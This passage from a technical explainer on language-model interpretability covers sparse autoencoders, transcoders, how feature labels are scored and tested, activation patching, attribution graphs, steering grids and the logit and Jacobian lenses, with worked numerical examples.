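| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest SAE had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They initialized each feature's encoder vector to equal its decoder direction, and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

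Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger an SAE must be to have a feature for it. The choice of training text also matters, because it determines how common each concept is. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) mapped 16,384 features from one of Google's SAEs and found that a great many concerned programming, probably because the training text contained so much code.

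Reconstruction alone is a poor basis for choosing an SAE's size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own feature, reconstructing everything perfectly with one active feature but explaining nothing. At the other extreme, Bushnaq notes that the model's original numbers also reconstruct the activation perfectly, but with no sparsity.

Researchers also don't agree on how many features should be active. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs that averaged from about 50 to 820 active features per token. Among SAEs averaging around 50, those with more explainable features tended to be better for steering, but this correlation had disappeared by 520. Jørgensen and Hansen later found usable steering features in both sparser and denser SAEs.

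Academic SAEs are still much smaller than Anthropic's were in 2024. Those of Wang and colleagues, for example, had about 16,000 features each. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes Google's SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so users don't have to guess the right layer in advance. These SAEs use JumpReLU, and a few have as many as a million features.

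### What the reconstruction leaves out

Much cruder methods can also explain 65% of the variance. The interpretability researcher stefanhex tried k-means, which sorts activations into clusters and replaces each activation with its cluster's average. This explained 72–87% of the variance in his test, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. He didn't take this as evidence for or against SAEs. His figures aren't directly comparable with Claude's because the models differ, but they show that a method can score high without breaking activations into features.

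Putting the reconstruction into the model is a better test, though the usual way of reporting it is very flattering. "Loss recovered" compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

Loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the loss is 2 originally, 3 with the SAE inserted and 13 with the residual stream replaced by zeros. The SAE has then recovered 91% of the loss. The score is this high because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any other replacement does well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%, but by their preferred measure, GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

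That 10% was the best result Bushnaq knew of when he criticised SAEs on these grounds. Several people who replied agreed that loss recovered is a misleading metric. Neel Nanda guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the damage and wanted to judge them on practical tasks. The following March, his team tested them on detecting harmful prompts, and the results didn't support his guess for that task.

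One response, used in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output, whereas an ordinary SAE only has to match the activation. A simpler and more common precaution is to compute the error h − ĥ and add it back whenever the SAE is in use, so that the model behaves normally until someone changes a feature. This protects the model's performance, but whatever the SAE missed remains unexamined in the error term.

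### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs often have several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. For example, separate features for algebra and geometry may replace one for mathematics. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one of Google's first Gemma Scope SAEs had one feature for words beginning with a capital "L" and another for words beginning with a lower-case "l". They detected such splits by giving a probe one SAE feature, then two, and looking for a jump in accuracy. Splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher can find both features and combine them.

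Absorption is worse because it is easy to miss. Another Gemma Scope SAE had a feature that activated on words beginning with "S" but did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead. Chanin and colleagues measured the cosine (the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one) between each feature and a probe for the first letter. The "short" feature's cosine with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly on that word, so it supplied a similar amount of the "S" direction.

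To check that this affected the model's answers, they removed features one at a time while the model named the word's first letter. Removing the "short" feature impaired its performance far more than removing any other. Removing only the part of that feature outside the "S" direction had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty leads to this absorption. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0), "short" has (0, 1), and the word "short" activates both at strength 1, giving (1, 1). Two separate features have a total strength of 2 and, with λ at 0.1, a penalty of 0.20. One feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41 reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 0.14. Since "short" always starts with S, merging the two never causes an error. TopK autoencoders have the same problem, because absorption frees one of the k active features to represent something else.

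Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It increased with the number of features and with sparsity, and no setting eliminated it. Their measure counts only cases where the main feature is off and a single other feature dominates, so it probably understates the problem. Someone using a feature to detect deception could look at its 20 strongest examples, find deception in all of them, and still not know that the feature stays off for one kind of deception.

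Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, are the main attempt to fix this. The researcher picks increasing sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, and training minimises the sum of several reconstruction errors:

|h − ĥ(m₁)|² + |h − ĥ(m₂)|² + |h − ĥ(m₃)|² + …

Here ĥ(m) uses only the first m features. If "starts with S" is among the first few hundred features and "short" is not, the small reconstruction can include the "starts with S" direction for the word "short" only if the "starts with S" feature is active, because no other feature in it can supply that direction.

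*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the method on artificial data in which narrow features always appeared with a broad one. In an ordinary SAE, the broad feature turned off whenever a narrow one turned on, and the Matryoshka version avoided this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs and reconstructed activations competitively. They didn't solve the problem completely. Google DeepMind (2025) adopted the technique for Gemma Scope 2.

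### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random numbers, and a different random seed gives a different SAE. If SAEs recovered the model's own features, the seed should affect only their order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by pairing each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

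Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For SAEs with 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the overlap was 42%, and when nine seeds were compared, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so any single run misses some good ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations and should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

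According to Google DeepMind, every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. A study that matched features between its layers may therefore have found more agreement than there really was.

The most thorough study so far makes the disagreement between training runs look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable features from the reconstruction had much less effect than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to be uninteresting, with automatic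 explanations describing 39% of them in terms of substrings, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

Unstable features tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space across runs, but each run divided that part up differently. The circle that some models use for the days of the week would plausibly cause this, since any of several sets of directions would cover it equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. When 20 true features shared a two-dimensional plane, the SAE features for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

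With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The older ReLU design had under 1% unstable features, but it explained 83–86% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main TopK setting. Researchers can also pool features from several runs and build a new SAE from the ones that recur. After brief further training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones, but the extra runs add to the cost.

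### Random baselines

Like the analysis of the dead salmon, an SAE can produce convincing results when there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reports that automatic tests rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, makes the more cautious claim that the scores are similar in many settings.

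This is less absurd than it sounds. A random network has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations in it, so an SAE can easily have a feature for a particular word. SAE researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automatic labelling method, according to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*

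Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features appeared consistently across seeds, although many still scored high for interpretability. Training a second SAE with a different seed is therefore a useful check on whether a feature reflects anything the model learned.

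Korznikov and colleagues left the model alone and randomised the SAE. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In another they could move, but only while keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The headline results were close:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
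| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The reconstruction and fact-changing figures come from the baseline whose directions started out random but could move during training. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, so training could still change these directions substantially. For comparison, two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to about 0.6. However, fixed random directions detected concepts as well as trained ones at one sparsity level, probably because some of the 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

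Their test on artificial data is stronger evidence. They made vectors of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known features, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

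So an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. But nobody knows whether real models pack features as tightly as 32 per dimension. The failure also depended heavily on the SAE's design: when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK only 3 out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

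### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place and gives no account of how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output:

Loss = |MLP(h) − ĥ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The advantage comes when a researcher traces one feature's effect on another. With SAEs, the path from an earlier feature to a later one runs through thousands of neurons, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. If transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j on the same token is

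aᵢ × (wᵢ·vⱼ)

Only aᵢ depends on the input. The dot product comes from the transcoders' weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used the same idea in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to compare a feature in GPT-2 small with every token in the vocabulary. The best matches included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Before anyone had looked at text that activates the feature, these matches suggested that it detects Polish and similar surnames.

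They also examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia 410M without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to show that either kind is easier to interpret. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs at balancing sparsity against lost performance.

A transcoder imitates the MLP, but it may compute the right output in a different way. Part of it may also be unnecessary, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. In newer cross-layer transcoders, one feature can contribute to the outputs of many later MLPs, so the same feature doesn't have to be found again at each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes dividing the active features between layers as needed, whereas ordinary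 TopK fixes the number for each layer.

### SAEs in use in 2026

The two companies that did most to develop SAEs now treat them differently. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced a huge collection of SAEs but said the team had given fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. The company's researchers start from a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look for active features that might explain it, such as features for distress or recognising a test.

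Even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of them about syntax or particular words. To get around this, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried averaging the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 7B over each turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one example, the assistant wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

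Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But averaging loses detail. When the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

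## Labelling a feature and testing the label

Training an SAE produces numbered features without labels. Templeton and colleagues gave the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to feature 31,164,353 in their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet after seeing that most of the text that activates it was about the bridge. The label is a guess and could be wrong. The feature might also respond to other things, fail to activate on many mentions of the bridge, or have little effect on whether the model talks about it.

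### Proposing a label

To label a feature, a researcher runs a lot of text through the model and collects passages where the feature is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, then looks for what the active passages share and the others lack. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a second language model usually writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded activations over 10 million tokens and showed Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages for each feature, with the activating tokens marked. They estimated that labelling costs $200 per million features. Testing the labels costs more, about $6,000 per million features for one of their cheaper tests.

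The label depends on which passages the second model sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, its labels were concise and fitted those passages well, but they often failed on passages with weaker activations. Labels based on passages of every activation strength covered more, though some were too broad to be informative. Templeton and colleagues faced the same choice with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones are also on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They kept the narrow label, partly because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

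Researchers can also write new passages to decide between labels. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that activated on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in some Python code. It might have been a feature for Python or for typos. They found that it also activated on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It activated on division by zero too, which involves no typo. They concluded that it responds to many kinds of errors in code.

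### The 0 to 3 rubric

To test the Golden Gate Bridge label, Templeton and colleagues took roughly 1,000 passages that activate the feature and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the label fitted each one:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The label fits the passage only vaguely, or fits a part far from the highlighted text |
| 2 | The label fits the highlighted text loosely, or fits something near it |
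| 3 | The label cleanly describes the highlighted text |

The passages with the strongest activations scored very well, and scores fell as activations got weaker. The researchers had picked this feature because it was easy to describe, so we can infer little from its result about the millions of other features.

The rubric measures specificity, which is how reliably the bridge is present when the feature is active. It can't measure sensitivity, how reliably the feature is active when the bridge is present, because Claude is given only passages on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. In every language, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

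*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a more general approach: generate new text from the label and check whether the feature activates. This could catch the absorption problem, in which a feature for words beginning with "S" stays off for "short". That feature could get full marks under the rubric.

### Predicting activation from the label

Another way to score a label is to give it to a model and ask the model to predict when the feature will activate. In simulation, which OpenAI used on GPT-2's neurons, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. In detection, the model only picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

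Paulo and colleagues found detection and fuzzing at least five times cheaper than simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores correlated most strongly with the human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Why a balanced test flatters a label

Many of these tests use about as many active passages as inactive ones, which makes labels look far better than they are. Suppose that a label catches 90% of the passages on which a feature is active and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The feature is active in 100 passages out of a million:

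| | Balanced test | A million passages |
|---|---|---|
| Active passages | 100 | 100 |
| Inactive passages | 100 | 999,900 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 99,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 0.09% |

The label flags about 100,000 passages, and about 90 of those flags are correct. Features this rare are normal, since Paulo and colleagues report that each SAE feature activates on under 0.01% of passages. For half its flags to be correct, the label could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 inactive passages. A test with 100 inactive passages can't measure a rate that low.

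Usually this means the label is too broad. The label "bridges" would fit nearly every passage that strongly activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it would also fit a huge number of passages that don't activate it. This may not matter to someone who sees that the feature is active and wants to know roughly why, but someone who assumes that the feature will activate whenever a bridge comes up will usually be wrong.

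Overall accuracy on the full million is no better as a score, because a label that predicts "never active" would be right 99.99% of the time. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) therefore uses the F1 score, which ignores the inactive passages that a label correctly leaves alone:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + wrong flags + missed cases)

In the example, F1 is 0.90 on the balanced test and about 0.002 on the million passages.

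*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example of how a score can fail to single out the best label. A neuron activates on pictures of dogs and cats but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If the score is only the share of activating pictures that fit the label, "animal" scores as high as "pet". If it is only the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron, "dog" scores as high as "pet". A score that counts both kinds of error, such as F1, is highest for "pet".

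They used this to test 18 scoring methods. First they removed half of a correct label's matches at random, then they added enough wrong matches to double the number. A good score should fall both times. Only five methods passed reliably, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when half the sample came from the strongest activations, a sampling method many researchers had been using. Balanced accuracy also failed. The failures were mostly on rare concepts. When a concept was present in more than 10% of the inputs, nearly every method's score fell after the wrong matches were added.

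Labels are also tested better when the inactive examples are harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes passages on which the feature is off but a feature with a similar direction is on. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, these might be passages about other suspension bridges. The paper also takes its labelling and test passages from separate articles, and has two language models test each other's labels. Using generated text is a less complete solution. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based only on generated text favour labels that are too narrow, because these tests don't count other passages that fit the label.

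### How far to trust a score

Even a well-designed test can give a different answer the second time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. In each cell, the first number is for the small Pythia 160M and the second for Apertus 8B:

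| What they changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random sample of passages | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Ranking features by detection score on two random samples of the same text produced top tens that overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Yet the average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four sources of text. An average over hundreds of features may therefore be fairly reliable even if individual scores are not.

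Differences between sources of text are partly legitimate, because a feature for code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain differences between random samples. The results also cast doubt on fuzzing, which agreed best with people in the earlier study. The two studies used different models for scoring, which may explain some of the conflict, and neither ranking is settled. Paulo and colleagues recommend scoring labels in more than one way where possible.

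In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers check the labels of an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B. Across their sessions, 45–51% of the features were rated well explained and 43–46% noisy, meaning that the activating passages had no common pattern. These figures are rough because each researcher rated only 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest, often badly. A more informative finding is that a rule based only on automatic scores passed as well explained 58% of the noisy features in a set of 233 that one of the team had checked more carefully with help from Claude.

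Some faults appear only when a researcher compares features. In the same SAE, one feature activated on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another activated only on "state". Each label looked fine by itself, but the first feature covered words beginning with "sta" with the arbitrary exception of "state".

### Ablation and activation patching

All these tests compare a label with the text that activates the feature. To find out what the feature does, a researcher has to change it. Ablation removes the feature's contribution by replacing the activation h with h − aw, where a is the feature's strength and w is its direction, and then running the rest of the model as usual. An SAE feature is off most of the time, so turning it off is a fairly gentle change. Setting a whole layer's output to zero is more disruptive and can ruin the model's answer for reasons unrelated to what the researcher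 is testing.

Activation patching avoids this by using a value from another real input, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends it over ablation in most situations. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted one). The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt. They then run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

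The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so here the difference is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives the formula for the share of the effect that the patch restores:

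(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 80%

The result can fall below 0% or above 100%, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. A patched difference of 5 would give 120%, and one of −2 would give −20%, which would mean the patch pushed the model further towards "Rome".

Probabilities would give a different result. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 98% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 95% in the patched run. By that measure, the patch restores 96% of the effect. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 100%, so they exaggerate some effects and hide others.

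What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If two features each carry enough information to produce "Paris", either one may be sufficient without being necessary.

The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so a feature for landmarks may have the same strength in both runs. Patching it would then change nothing, even if the model's answer depends on it.

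### Attribution graphs

Patching tests one place at a time. An attribution graph tries to show how all the active features combined to produce one output. A well-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They built the graph in five steps:

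1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLPs. Putting it in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active. They held the attention shares at their values in the original model and added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the real MLP's. With these corrections, the replacement gives the same output as the original on this prompt.
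3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to each later one. With attention fixed, a contribution is the earlier feature's strength times a constant, and the contributions to a feature add up to its input.
4. They removed the features and connections that mattered least to the answer, then labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.
5. They changed the groups in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

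In the finished graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital, and the two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as a middle step, because the replacement would not have changed the answer if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

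The third step is addition. Suppose a feature promoting "Austin" has an input of 5, of which 3 comes from Texas features, 1.5 from features for naming a capital and 0.5 from error terms. The graph then attributes 60% of the input to Texas, 30% to naming a capital and 10% to error terms, which no one can interpret.

The replacement model explains only part of the original model's computation. It takes the attention shares as given, so the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last token but not why the attention heads moved it. The error terms make the outputs match without explaining anything. Without such corrections, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The fifth step has to use the original model because a transcoder may not work the way the MLP does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying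 graph for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Input features and output features

Readers rely on labels to understand a graph, but a label based on the text that activates a feature may miss what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, so its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. They also scored labels by how well they described the effect of changing a feature. Features that scored well on fuzzing tended to score slightly worse on this test.

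Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They first compared each feature's direction with the model's stored vector for every token, and listed the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took whichever of the 20 tokens then ranked highest:

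Output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability, minus the same quantity without the change

For a token near the top of the ranking, the part in brackets is almost 1, so the score is roughly the increase in its probability. Two features from Gemma 2 show the contrast:

| Feature | Input score | Output score | Result of turning it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Primary", layer 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | No clear effect, then "school" over and over |
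| "Hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.81 | A fluent sentence about a girl's hair |

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, while features in between often scored low on both. But the input score counts only matching tokens, so a feature for an abstract idea could score zero and still have a good label.

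Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes steering with SAEs two to three times better on AxBench, a standard benchmark. Much of that gain comes from the choice of baseline. At layer 20, the benchmark's creators had reported a score of 0.191 for SAEs, but Arad and colleagues got 0.293 without any filter and 0.546 with their strictest one, so the filter improved their own result by a factor of about 1.9. At layer 31, it raised their result from 0.387 to 0.470, a factor of about 1.2. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to change it.

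### Looking at what comes next

Two features can share a label and activate on the same word but affect the model's output differently. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to mean "green". Both activated on similar text and promoted similar tokens. Turning down one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while turning down the other had no effect.

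The two features had different effects because they feed different later features. The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for writing colour codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, turning down the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

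They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature per group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right one |
|---|---|
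| Activating text | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual evidence for a label, Opus did barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but labels still need to be tested. Ten groups is a small sample. The groups also contain only features that are hard to tell apart, so the usual evidence probably works better on an ordinary choice of features.

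### Steering grids

Researchers often confirm a label by turning the feature up or down once and checking that the output changes as expected. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) argues that one setting is too few. Its grid covers a range of strengths for the feature alone, for several features together and for random directions.

One feature in Qwen3 1.7B seemed to stand for disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If that label named what the feature causes, turning it up should produce at least as many disclaimers:

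| Amount of the feature's direction added | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3% |
| −500 | 73% |
| 0 | 88% |
| +500 | 34% |
| +1,000 | 0% |

At +500, the model dropped the disclaimers and described itself as deep in contemplation. Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed the researchers' check for intact text, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Turning a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B down to −200 left the text varied and coherent. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, which fits the label, but every answer also used a collective "we", which would not be expected from the label.

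The second part of the grid shows how testing features one at a time can mislead. Turning down any one of three Qwen features at −500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Turning down all three together produced, in 7 of 72 answers, the outline of a recipe with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. The same thing happened in none of 360 answers for five other sets of three features, and in 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations about as much. A researcher who turned down the three features only separately would have concluded that the model didn't need them for recipes.

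It isn't clear how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further clean examples of a feature switching from one behaviour to another, though at high strengths Qwen's text was often too damaged to show one. On Llama 3.1 8B, turning down a single feature harder did about as much damage as turning down three, so some of the joint effect there probably came from the size of the change.

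### A checklist for accepting a label

- Write the label from strong and weak activations, and test it on passages from other documents.
- Include inactive passages that nearly fit the label, such as ones that activate a similar feature.
- Estimate how many of the label's flags would be right at the feature's natural frequency, and report F1 or correlation alongside any balanced score.
- Search for text that fits the label but leaves the feature off, and check whether a neighbouring feature activates on it instead.
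- Repeat the scoring on a fresh random sample. If the feature's score changes a lot, read the passages yourself.
- Record the source of the text, the number of passages and the models that wrote and scored the label.
- Before claiming that the feature causes anything, ablate or patch it on several pairs of prompts, in both directions, and measure the logit difference.
- Turn the feature up and down at several strengths, compare it with random directions of the same size, and read the output for repetition.
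- If one feature has no effect, try it together with similar features before ruling it out.
- Word the label to match the tests it passed. "Activates on disclaimers" needs much less evidence than "makes the model give disclaimers".

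## Translating internal states into words

Some tools skip the labelling step by describing an activation in words instead of returning numbered features. These descriptions still need testing, because a fluent description can be wrong, just as a label can.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats the output of a middle layer as if it came from the last layer. It compares the residual stream at that layer with the model's stored vector for each token, as the model does after its last layer, and lists the tokens that score highest. This works well near the end of the model but less well in earlier layers, because they use different directions for the same content.

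The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They take the residual stream h at one layer and one token t, and differentiate the final layer's vector with respect to it, at that token and every later one. Each result is a Jacobian, a matrix showing how much each number in the final vector would change if a number in h changed slightly. They average these matrices over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

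J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

If u is the model's stored output vector for a word, the word's score (ignoring a rescaling step) is

u · (Jh) = (uJ) · h

So every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, uJ, at each layer. The logit lens is the special case where J leaves every vector unchanged.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the output vector for "spider" were (0, 1). Suppose also that the later layers turned (1, 0) into (0, 1) on average. The logit lens would give a middle-layer activation of (1, 0) a score of 0 for "spider". The Jacobian lens would first convert the activation to (0, 1), giving it a score of 1.

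A Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the model is using a concept in that prompt. Averaging across prompts keeps the general tendency, so the words at the top of the list are those that an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each activation contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed to "6".

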